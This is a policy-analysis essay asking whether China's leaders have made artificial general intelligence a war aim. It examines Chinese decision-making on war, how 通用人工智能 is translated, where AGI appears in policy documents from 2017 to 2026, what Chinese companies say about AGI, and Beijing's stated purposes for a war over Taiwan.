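# Whether China's leaders have made artificial general intelligence a war aim

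## What would it mean for AGI to be a war aim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many American officials and executives describe their efforts as a race between the two countries. The two countries could also go to war over Taiwan, a self-governing island that the Chinese Communist Party regards as part of China. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mostly there, and developers need many of them to train large AI models. This overlap raises the question of whether China's leaders see AGI as a reason to go to war, whether to gain it, to keep it from the United States, or to strike before an American AGI arrives.

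A wrong answer in either direction would be harmful. ChinaTalk, in *An anon asks the question*, pointed out that American talk of an AI race depends on the assumption that China is sprinting towards AGI too. That assumption already shapes policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the wish to secure an AGI lead over China reportedly helped motivate the Biden administration's controls on chip exports, and that American AI companies invoke Chinese AGI when they argue against regulation. Combined with that assumption, a mistaken belief that Beijing would go to war for AGI would give each side grounds to arm for a fight the other may not intend. If governments instead overlooked a real war aim, they would watch for the wrong warning signs. If a new export rule or a breakthrough at an American laboratory could bring an attack closer, planners who follow only Taiwan's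 politics would miss it.

### Who decides on war

On paper, several bodies share the decision. The *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily's English text, 2018) gives the National People's Congress, the national legislature, the power to decide on questions of war and peace. When the congress is not in session, its Standing Committee can declare a state of war, but only after an armed attack or to honour a treaty of common defence. The president then proclaims it. The State Council, China's cabinet, manages the development of national defence, and the Central Military Commission (CMC) leads the armed forces.

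The route is shorter for Taiwan. Article 8 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) lets the State Council and the CMC decide on "non-peaceful means" and carry them out without a prior vote by the legislature. The two bodies must then report promptly to the legislature's Standing Committee.

In practice, the Communist Party's leaders have final authority over military decisions, and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), serve the party rather than the state, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. Xi Jinping is the party's general secretary and chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC). He also leads the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials, and its seven-man Standing Committee. Eight Asian and Western military attachés told reporters that the Standing Committee would make the final decision on Taiwan and that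 the CMC would draw up and carry out the battle plan, according to the Taipei Times (2022).

The attachés are well placed, but they are still outsiders. In a study of Chinese crisis decisions for the Carnegie Endowment (2012), Michael Swaine cautioned that very little detailed and reliable information exists on the subject, especially on informal dealings among the top leaders. He relied heavily on interviews with Chinese scholars and analysts, and could say only that the general secretary and "at least some" other members of the Standing Committee would take part in such decisions.

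Since then power has moved towards Xi. He put the CMC, under his own direction, at the top of national security decision-making, according to *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen, 2023). The constitution has long made the CMC's chairman responsible for its decisions, but Xi's predecessors let a uniformed vice chairman make most of the important ones, according to *The Danger in the Middle* (Wuthnow, 2026). Xi took that power back, then purged the officers around him. Of the six he appointed to the commission in October 2022, only Zhang Shengmin, a political commissar with no combat experience, remained by early 2026. The party raised Zhang to the Politburo in October 2026, and he and Xi are now the commission's only members, according to the Associated Press report *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*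 (ABC News, 2026).

So the intentions that matter are those of the "Party leadership", which here means only Xi, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and what is left of the CMC. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian suggests that anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI ask what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. A company founder who dreams of AGI or a colonel who writes about it can't set a war aim, but either can shed light on the climate in which the leadership thinks.

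### Aims, triggers, instruments and timing

A war aim is what a state fights to obtain, keep or prevent. One way to identify it is to ask on what terms the leadership would stop fighting. A clear example is in Article 8 of the Anti-Secession Law, where the stated purpose of force is to protect China's "sovereignty and territorial integrity".

The same article also lists three triggers for the use of force: secession in fact, a major incident that would lead to secession, or the complete exhaustion of possibilities for peaceful reunification. People often confuse aims with triggers. In his foreword to Kamphausen, Karl Eikenberry, a retired American general, names three potential triggers of a crisis between Washington and Beijing. An accident between forces operating close together and a misreading of each other's moves in space or cyberspace are both triggers. The third item, a decision by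 Xi to use force to gain control of the South China Sea or Taiwan, also contains an aim, which is control of that territory. The difference matters because the volume's contributors judge that Beijing probably treats crises as chances to change the status quo in its favour. A collision at sea could therefore start a war that Beijing then fought for an aim it already had.

An instrument of war is a capability that helps a country achieve its war aim. Software that picks out targets on Taiwan's airfields is one example. A very good version might make an attack more tempting, but nobody would invade Taiwan in order to use it.

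The timing of a war is also separate from its aim. Xi has told the PLA to be ready for a full-scale conflict over Taiwan by 2027. Wuthnow doubts that it will meet the deadline after the purges. He thinks the danger will be greatest in the late 2020s and early 2030s, when new commanders will have settled in and Xi will still be in charge. In his account, the goal throughout is unification with Taiwan, while the likelihood that Xi acts on it changes.

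Finally, a peacetime priority is a goal that the leadership ranks highly and can pursue without fighting anyone. For example, at a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for AI development that is self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

### Five roles AGI could play

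Applied to AGI, these distinctions yield five possible roles. Each has a number and a short name, for use from here on.

1. Prize: China would fight to obtain AGI or the means of building it, for instance by capturing TSMC's chip factories.
2. Denial: China would fight to stop the United States from building or keeping AGI, for instance by cutting off its supply of advanced chips.
3. Timing: the prospect of AGI would lead China to fight sooner or later than it otherwise would, for some other aim.
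4. Instrument: China would use AGI, or lesser AI, to fight a war over something else.
5. Peacetime goal: China would pursue AGI for growth, prestige or security, with no connection to a war.

Only prize (role 1) and denial (role 2) are war aims in the strict sense, and they would call for different kinds of war. An army that wants the factories as a prize has to capture them in working order and keep the engineers and foreign suppliers they depend on. It could achieve denial by destroying the factories.

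However, a country that conquered Taiwan would gain TSMC's factories, or their ruins, even if it had never wanted them. The factories count as a war aim only if wanting them changed China's decisions, for example if the PLA planned its campaign around taking them intact, or if Beijing accepted a war that it would not have fought for the island alone.

Timing (role 3) is the borderline case. It includes what scholars of war call a preventive motive, a reason to fight now because a rival is expected to be stronger later. It also includes reasons to wait, such as a leadership's expectation that its own AI will give it an advantage in five years. The test is what Beijing would do without AGI if everything else stayed the same. If it would still attack Taiwan, but in 2032 instead of 2028, AGI changed only the date. If it would have put off an attack indefinitely, AGI helped cause the war, perhaps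 decisively, but Beijing's aim was still Taiwan. AGI would be the aim here only if Beijing would call off the attack in return for a halt to American AGI development, with Taiwan's status unchanged, which would make this a case of denial (role 2).

Most confusion arises over the two remaining roles, because evidence for them is plentiful and looks relevant. Proof that the PLA is buying AI for targeting establishes AI as an instrument (role 4), and proof that the party is spending heavily on AGI research establishes AGI as a peacetime goal (role 5). Experts disagree on the second point. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* presents the pursuit of AGI as a top-priority project of the party's technology planners, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke hold that China's top leaders have yet to make it a national priority or target. Even if the Jamestown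 analysis is right in every detail, it describes something China does in peacetime and leaves open whether Beijing would fight for AGI.

### What "prioritised" would require

Claims that Beijing has "prioritised" AGI also need a standard. Here the word means that the party leadership has ranked AGI above other goals and changed plans, money or timing as a result. If AGI ranked high as a war aim, one would expect commanders to reserve units for capturing chip factories, planners to accept heavier losses to avoid damaging the factories, or the leadership to bring forward the date of an attack against military advice. Signs of a high peacetime priority would be budgets, targets and officials whose careers depend on meeting them.

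Mentioning AGI in a plan meets neither standard. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030, contains a Chinese term that some readers translate as AGI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* put the passage at less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A reply in the same discussion reasonably countered that a five-year plan sets the top-level focus, usually feeds into the promotion criteria for provincial chiefs, and so commits state resources in a way that earlier AI plans did not. That is a reason to track state spending after the plan's adoption. But the passage does not rank AGI among the state's priorities, and any ranking that the plan did lead to would concern peacetime.

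### Two readings of 通用人工智能

The Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "for general use", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Translators can therefore render it as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The second means AI that can be used for many tasks, without implying human-level ability.

The choice of translation can make a routine sentence sound momentous. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能. The South China Morning Post, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, reported this as attention to "the development of AGI". Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, used "general artificial intelligence". Heide added that the state-run Economic Daily, explaining the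 Politburo's statement, had defined the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition is ambitious but includes no comparison with human beings.

Specialists differ on which reading to assume. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the Chinese term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, equal it or exceed it. Hannas and Chang were more definite in a later interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, by which time their team had studied thousands of documents. They said that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They added that the AI researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel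 was popularising in English as AGI.

This is good evidence about how AI researchers write but weaker evidence about officials, who may have picked up the phrase long after it was coined and used it in industrial policy. For a party document, it seems safer to start from the broad range of meanings in the 2022 study and use the context to decide which one is meant.

A Chinese text translated as being about "general purpose" AI may still be about AGI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used "general purpose" when it translated Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview with Song-Chun Zhu, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A translator's note explains that Chinese writers usually use the original term to mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. But Zhu described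 something close to AGI. He said such a system must complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions based on its own values, and he proposed testing it by standards modelled on the development of human infants.

Another clue is the use of English letters. A Chinese author who writes "AGI" in Latin script has usually chosen the international term along with its associations, as two scholars at China's National Defense University did in a January 2025 article for the PLA's newspaper. Even then, the author's meaning needs checking. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society's account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", which is near the definition used here. It also describes an "AGI Bar" in the city, where the letters are a joke about hype.

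If a document might bear on war, whether it means general-purpose AI or AGI determines which roles it can support. General-purpose AI spreads gradually through an economy and has no definite endpoint, so a sentence about it is normally evidence of a peacetime goal (role 5). AGI at least suggests a threshold that one country could cross before another. Without such a threshold, it is hard to see why anyone would start a war to stop a rival from reaching AGI, or hurry to fight before the rival reached it.

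## What do China's top policy documents say about AGI?

Three of the main texts on AI that China's central authorities issued between 2017 and late 2026 contain the term 通用人工智能, each time in no more than a clause. The rest, including Xi's major speeches on AI, do not contain it.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Contains 通用人工智能? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Yes, in a list of research topics |
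| October 2018 | Study session on AI | Politburo | No |
| April 2023 | Statement on the economy | Politburo | Yes, in one phrase |
| April 2025 | Study session on AI | Politburo | No |
| August 2025 | AI+ plan | State Council | No |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National People's Congress | Yes, in one clause |
| March 2026 | Government Work Report | Premier Li Qiang | No |
| July 2026 | Two speeches on science and AI | Xi Jinping | No |
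| October 2026 | Opinions on "new quality productive forces" | Central Committee and State Council | No |

These texts carry different weight. Politburo statements and Xi's speeches come directly from the party leadership. The public sees only summaries of Politburo study sessions, however, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on one of Xi's July speeches. State Council plans are instructions to ministries and provinces. Five-year plans pass through the national legislature and guide policy for years, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China.

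### From the 2017 plan to the AI+ plan

The best-known goal in the State Council's 2017 plan was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The term 通用人工智能 appears much further down, in a list of basic research topics that includes "data-driven" mathematical models and theory for it. That item has no date or target of its own. Here the term is better translated as "general-purpose AI" than as "artificial general intelligence", and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, considers that reading safe.

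Matthew Johnson disagrees in an October 2025 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, which makes the fullest case that AGI has become central to Chinese strategy. He starts with the 2017 plan, citing both the research topic and the drafters' call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, however, generalisation (泛化) is a model's ability to perform well on data it was not trained on, which engineers want in narrow systems such as spam filters as much as in AGI.

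In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. Qianlong's *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026), an article on Beijing's official news site, says he called the development of "new-generation AI" a strategic question that would affect whether China could seize the opportunities of a new technological and industrial revolution. He also described AI as a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term "artificial general intelligence".

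In an April 2023 statement on the economy, the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. ChatGPT was then five months old, and Chinese officials were responding to chatbots that could handle many kinds of task, so "general-purpose AI" is a slightly better translation. But the Economic Daily's definition mentions autonomy and creativity, so the term could also mean AGI. This is the only one of the three uses of the term that came directly from the party leadership.

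Xi returned to AI at the April 2025 study session, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. He called for practical applications, but he also told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", in Johnson's translation, and asked for advances in basic theory. Johnson takes this as tacit endorsement of AGI. The choice of speaker is better evidence. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the session, sees AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, according to Qian. So the Politburo heard from someone who takes AGI seriously, though it is unclear from the published summary whether he talked about it that day.

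The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 set adoption targets of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. China could meet both targets with AI far short of AGI, and developing AGI in a laboratory would not by itself meet them. Johnson writes that the plan "codified AGI-linked targets" and in effect made "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernisation, but the plan does not use the term AGI. AI Safety in China describes the term's appearance in the Five-Year Plan seven months later as the first in a major national policy document since 2023.

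### The Five-Year Plan's clause

The 15th Five-Year Plan lists technologies that the state will encourage, including multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and swarm intelligence. It then calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries.

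Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan disagree on how to translate the term. The writer Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts it with American definitions that stress human-like intelligence. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society takes the clause to be about AGI.

Qian offers the best argument for Triolo's reading. The drafters mention general-purpose large models separately, so 通用人工智能 presumably means something else. They also write of exploring pathways towards it, which counts against reading the term as the name of a broader field. General-purpose AI was already on sale all over China in March 2026, so planners had no need to explore pathways towards it. "AGI" is therefore a better translation here than in either of the earlier texts, as long as it keeps some of the vagueness of the Chinese.

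Even with that translation, the clause is not a strong one. "Explore" is a mild verb, whereas for advanced chips the plan calls for "extraordinary measures", as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives in his testimony (2026). AI Safety in China reads "exploring pathways" as a sign that Beijing has neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one route. The plan mentions AGI only once, though it mentions AI often. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, in DigiChina's forum, while AI Safety in China counted 30. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, according to Qian.

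The Government Work Report, which Premier Li Qiang delivered the same month, sets out the year's priorities and does not mention AGI. In DigiChina, Costigan infers that planners thought AGI was important enough to include in a five-year document but not pressing enough for a one-year one, which seems right.

The clause may well have come from local officials and scientists rather than the national leadership. If AI Safety in China is right that the term had been absent from major national documents since 2023, then the party's proposals for the Five-Year Plan, published in 2025, lacked it too. But a similar phrase had been in use since at least May 2023, when the city of Beijing promised support for "exploring new paths toward AGI", in Johnson's translation, through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Qian finds other parts of the passage in speeches by Chinese scientists. Zhou Bowen, who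 directs the Shanghai AI Lab, talked in 2024 about combining generalist and specialist models on the way to AGI, and Zhang Ya-qin of Tsinghua University linked swarms of agents to collective intelligence in a 2025 speech on AGI.

### Central statements since March 2026

Xi gave two substantial speeches on technology in July 2026. The first, *在国家科学技术奖励大会、两院院士大会、中国科协第十一次全国代表大会上的讲话* (2026), was addressed to the country's leading scientists. He listed AI first among the frontier fields that would receive major state projects, which also included quantum technology and the life sciences, and warned that such technologies were a double-edged sword.

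Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In Xinhua's official English version, *Full text* (2026), he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" The question is closer to the idea of AGI than anything in his earlier published remarks on AI. He also demanded that AI always remain under human control and called for measures against a loss of control. According to Arcesati, this was his first known reference to that danger from AI specifically, though he had raised it in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. She doubts the speech shows that Chinese leaders share Western researchers' worries about superintelligence. Most of the speech concerned economic growth, international rules and help for developing countries. The Chinese text, which Xinhua released as *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), never mentions 通用人工智能 (artificial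 general intelligence).

On 9 October 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on "new quality productive forces", the party's term for growth driven by technology (中共中央 国务院, 2026). Few Chinese policy documents rank higher. The two bodies order the full implementation of the AI+ plan and call for breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technologies. They name the industries of the future as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and sixth-generation mobile networks. AGI is not on the list, though it would have been an obvious candidate. They also warn officials against blindly chasing novelty and inflating bubbles.

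The term is common below the level of top policy documents. In November 2026, Guangming Daily, a party newspaper for intellectuals, ran *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?") by Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a cybersecurity centre under the industry ministry. Fan (2026) puts the English letters "AGI" after the Chinese term and argues that society needs a general AI it can observe and restrain. Such usage makes the AGI reading of the Five-Year Plan more credible. But Fan opens by asking whether humanity needs AGI at all, which would be a strange question to raise in the party press if the leadership had already committed the nation to it.

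In August the same newspaper carried an overview of AI policy by Sui Jigang, who heads a policy research unit at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *抢抓人工智能发展历史机遇* (Sui, 2026) reviews the main central documents since 2015. Sui describes the Five-Year Plan as extending AI from research to industry, public welfare and social governance, but his summary of the plan leaves out AGI.

### Is the state pursuing AGI?

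Participants in this debate accept that China wants to lead in AI, but they disagree about whether its leaders want AGI, in large part because they disagree about what counts as evidence.

Johnson relies heavily on the phrase "new-generation AI". The 2017 plan listed theory for 通用人工智能 under that heading, and Xi later used the phrase, so Johnson infers that Xi had AGI in mind. But the heading covered everything in the plan. By the same reasoning, Xi endorsed every other topic in it as a strategic goal, which would not show which topics he prioritized. Johnson is also inconsistent about when the term entered policy. He quotes it from the 2017 plan, then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" it by name.

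The criticism that Johnson relies on an ambiguous term is strongest for his examples from industry and the provinces. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries. Johnson concludes that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy". But a general large model is the kind of system behind today's chatbots, and the Five-Year Plan's drafters distinguished such models from 通用人工智能. In the winter of 2023–24, Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in "general AI", with more than 120 companies in Inner Mongolia's and more than 300 project teams in Anhui's. Anhui offered subsidies to some of the winners that set up in the province. Both contests were in applying AI, so "general AI" there most naturally means general-purpose AI.

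His evidence about research institutions is much better. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which makes the weaker reading unlikely. The Chinese Academy of Sciences founded an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai began its own AGI programme in April 2025. Hannas and Chang also think the state's pursuit of AGI is real.

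Song-Chun Zhu, who runs the publicly funded Beijing institute and the one at Peking University, recently described the Beijing institute's work at the Shanghai conference. Guangming Online's *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”* (2026) reports that his team is explicitly pursuing AGI, partly through a simulator of a whole society built from anonymised data on about a million people. A high-tech district in Wuhan uses the simulator for tasks such as easing traffic and assessing policies.

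The institutions show that the Chinese state pays attention to AGI. They are weaker evidence that the leadership ranks it highly, and Zhu's speech gives reason to doubt it. He complained that Chinese researchers mostly refine American ideas, and said that the industry wastes resources by confusing large language models with AGI and by trusting in ever more computing power. The head of the state's flagship institute would probably not describe the field that way if Beijing were directing a concerted national drive. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, also seems to be still making the case for AGI. Guangming Online's *坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路* (2026) summarises an article in which he calls AGI the commanding height of future industries, admits that China trails the leaders and asks for stronger guidance from the state.

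Chan told Congress in April 2026 that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI". He says they treat AI as a general-purpose technology and want it used in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was making a similar case by June 2025, before the AI+ plan existed. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, he and Loke call the story of a race between the United States and China powerful but misleading, because China's strategy puts long-term development first.

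Spending seems to give them some support. Chan puts Alibaba's planned investment in AI at $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and, as Chan acknowledges, these companies also have far less capital, so the same gap might exist even if the government badly wanted AGI.

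Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, is more revealing. After Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing restricted imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan's earlier article. A leadership racing to build AGI would have wanted every H200 it could get, but Beijing accepted slower AI development for the sake of independence in chips. Johnson, who thinks the party wants AGI that no foreigner can cut off, could answer that this independence serves AGI in the long run. That is possible, but a government willing to wait for AGI is less likely to think it must reach it by a deadline.

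Chan's side also has a weakness, because it relies on official language and programmes. Qian warns against judging how hard China is working on advanced AI by mentions of AGI in speeches and plans. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published work on a system that feeds its own experience back into training and had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American companies would call this a step towards AI that improves itself, but the institute presented it in terms of the AI+ plan's adoption targets. Qian adds that state-backed laboratories interpret the plan "creatively" to justify research aimed at AGI.

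So the absence of the word from a document doesn't prove that nobody is working on AGI. But scientists present their AGI research as a contribution to AI adoption, which suggests that they have no order from the leadership to build AGI that they could cite instead. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will transform everything. That fits the texts better than either Johnson's claim of a top-priority project or Chan's flat denial. The state funds AGI research and has given it a clause in the national plan, but in the one visible case where it had to choose between faster AI progress and another goal, it chose the other goal.

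### What the companies want

Some Chinese companies talk about AGI far more boldly than the state does. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, "the ultimate goal". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said he wants to create AGI. According to Qian, Liang said in 2025 that his company was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and programming, natural language, and combining text with other kinds of data.

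Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), described building a "brain" first, then giving it hands and feet so that it can learn from the results of its actions. Wu also thinks that AI must learn from the physical world to improve itself, because existing data contains only what people have already expressed. Qian notes that Zhang was speaking shortly before Zhipu went public, when grand aims are good for business.

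Wu's prediction shows what Alibaba wants investors, engineers and perhaps officials to believe. Johnson cites it as a sign that the party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary, which confuses a company with the government that regulates it. If anything, the difference in wording suggests the opposite, since the company states an "ultimate goal" while the national plan refers only to pathways to explore. Chinese companies also disagree about AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says that China's focus is on using AI to solve practical problems of development, and Qian reports that many Chinese specialists in AI governance see DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, as the only companies really pursuing AGI.

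The state influences these companies mostly by means other than telling them to build AGI. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Charles Sun of Yale describes subsidies and procurement rules that make it cheaper to follow national priorities than to ignore them. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because large public contracts had come to depend on compatibility with Chinese hardware. Costigan adds that companies know the boundaries. Their founders may talk about AGI, but officials have made clear that it should not become the country's only approach to AI.

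### Do any of these texts connect AGI with war or Taiwan?

None of the passages on 通用人工智能 mentions war, Taiwan or the armed forces. The Five-Year Plan covers Taiwan and defence in other chapters. Xi did not mention Taiwan in his speech at the Shanghai conference. His main complaint about security was that some countries stretch national security to cover AI and put their own safety above that of others.

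The 2017 plan comes closest to a military connection. It calls for civilian AI research to support military command and defence equipment, which makes AI an instrument of war (role 4), but the passage concerns AI in general rather than AGI specifically.

Martial language is easier to find. Chorzempa points out in DigiChina that the Five-Year Plan speaks of storming heavily fortified positions and winning the strategic initiative amid fierce international competition. Tang's "commanding height" is a similar metaphor. Sui also uses it, and explains that AI is a focus of technological and economic competition between states, over core technologies, supply chains and international rules. Chinese planners write about semiconductors and manufacturing in this style too. The language is evidence of rivalry and of how much the party wants to win, but not of a plan to go to war over the technology.

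Even Johnson, who finds the most about AGI in these documents, describes a peacetime goal (role 5), a project of "geoeconomic power" to modernise China, close the gap with American companies and spread Chinese systems abroad.

These are mostly economic documents, and a government would not announce a war aim in an industrial plan, so the fact that they don't mention war is weak evidence by itself. The low priority they give AGI is stronger evidence that it is not a war aim. A leadership prepared to risk a war over AGI would have strong reasons to seek it by every peaceful means first, and that would take orders to ministries, provinces, banks and thousands of companies. Beijing has issued such orders for chips and for the adoption of AI, but for AGI it has published only one clause about exploring it.

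## What does Beijing say a war over Taiwan would be for?

A war aim is more likely to appear in Beijing's statements on Taiwan than in its industrial plans. In those statements, the only purpose of force is to bring Taiwan under Beijing's rule, or at least to stop it from separating permanently. The 2005 Anti-Secession Law, the State Council's 2022 white paper on Taiwan and the Taiwan chapter of the 15th Five-Year Plan do not mention AI, AGI, semiconductors or TSMC. Officials discuss TSMC at press briefings, but mainly to criticise Taiwan's government and the United States.

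### The law on the use of force

The National People's Congress passed the Anti-Secession Law when Taiwan's president was Chen Shui-bian of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects Beijing's claim to the island. Under Article 1, the law's purposes are to oppose secession, promote peaceful reunification, keep the peace in the Taiwan Strait, preserve sovereignty and territorial integrity, and safeguard "the fundamental interests of the Chinese nation". Of these, Article 8, which authorises force, repeats only sovereignty and territorial integrity. It omits the "fundamental interests", which could cover almost anything, including technology.

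The law also gives some idea of the terms on which Beijing might stop fighting. Article 7 lists subjects for talks with Taiwan, including a formal end to hostilities, the steps towards reunification, the political status of Taiwan's authorities and their room to act abroad. Industry is not on the list, and science and technology appear only in Article 6, among the exchanges the state should encourage, along with culture, health and sports.

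These articles limit Beijing's stated justification for a war more than its motives. One of the three conditions for force is that the possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted, and the law contains no test for that, so Beijing alone would decide. A leadership that wanted to fight for some other reason, such as chips, could invoke this condition without disclosing the real reason.

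### The 2022 white paper

The State Council made a much fuller case in a white paper, *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022). The paper was the first on Taiwan since Xi took power, and it came out within a week of a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In the English text posted by the Chinese Consulate General in Penang, the State Council calls reunification "indispensable" to national rejuvenation, the party's term for restoring China's strength and standing. It also calls reunification the only way to prevent another foreign occupation of Taiwan, defeat attempts to contain China, and protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests.

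A technological motive would fit most easily under containment or "development interests". However, the State Council's specific complaints about American actions concern arms sales, official contacts with Taipei, military provocation and bills in support of Taiwan. It does not mention restrictions on technology.

When the white paper mentions technology, it presents it as a means to unification. The State Council lists China's growing "technological strength", along with its economy and armed forces, as a curb on separatists and foreign interference. It notes that the mainland's economy was about seven times the size of Taiwan's in 1980 and more than 22 times in 2021, and it expects the mainland's influence over the island to keep growing. A government that believed this would have a reason to wait. Such documents usually express confidence, so this is weak evidence of what the leaders think,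 but it counts slightly against a preventive motive for war.

The State Council comes closest to mentioning chips when it promises that Taiwan would enjoy "smoother industrial and supply chains" after reunification, which it presents as a benefit to Taiwan. It also promises other countries that reunification would not harm their legitimate economic interests on the island. If Beijing kept that promise, TSMC could keep supplying its American customers, which China would want to prevent in a war of denial (role 2).

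The State Council says peaceful reunification is its first choice. It refuses to rule out force, but says it would go to war only as a last resort, if separatists or outsiders forced it to by crossing its red lines.

The law and the white paper both predate Washington's first broad controls on AI chips for China, imposed in October 2022, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT the following month. They show that Beijing had a reason to fight over Taiwan before the competition over AGI began, but not whether it has acquired another since.

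### Statements from the 2022 Party Congress to 2026

Xi addressed the 20th Party Congress on 16 October 2022, nine days after the chip controls. According to Xinhua (2022), he promised to strive for peaceful reunification but never to renounce force, and said the threat of force was directed at outside interference and a few separatists. Radio Free Asia (2022) quoted him as saying that "complete unification of our country must be realized". The aim in these passages is unification, as in the white paper.

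The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, is a better test. China had by then been under the chip controls for more than three years, and another chapter of the plan has a clause about AGI. Chapter 60, on Taiwan, is mostly about economic and social ties. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to build a common market across the Strait, help Taiwanese companies list on mainland stock exchanges and set up zones for industrial cooperation in places such as Kunshan and Dongguan. The chapter does not mention chips, though they would have been an obvious subject for such cooperation. It calls for a resolute fight against separatists but does not mention the use of force.

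The chapter also omits the phrase "peaceful reunification", as an earlier annual report by the premier had done. When a reporter asked the State Council's Taiwan Affairs Office about that earlier omission in March 2025, its spokesman Chen Binhua warned of "resolute actions" if separatists crossed a red line, according to Xinhua's *Mainland warns of action if ‘Taiwan independence’ crosses red line* (2025). The office later confirmed that peaceful reunification was still the basic policy.

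The Department of War, until recently called the Defense Department, took such omissions seriously in its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The report cites them alongside China's large military operations around Taiwan and concludes that Beijing is now trying to force Taiwan into unification by constant pressure, when it might once have settled for deterring independence. If that is right, Beijing has become more impatient, but its goal is still unification.

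Since late 2025 Beijing has also campaigned to persuade Taiwan of the benefits of union. Spokespeople at the Taiwan Affairs Office's briefings have promised better infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Peaceful reunification to bring opportunities to Taiwan* (2026), and a stronger cultural identity and greater social well-being, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). At the same briefing in May 2026, the spokeswoman Zhang Han called reunification an unstoppable historical trend, according to Xinhua's *More people in Taiwan envision prospect after reunification* (2026).

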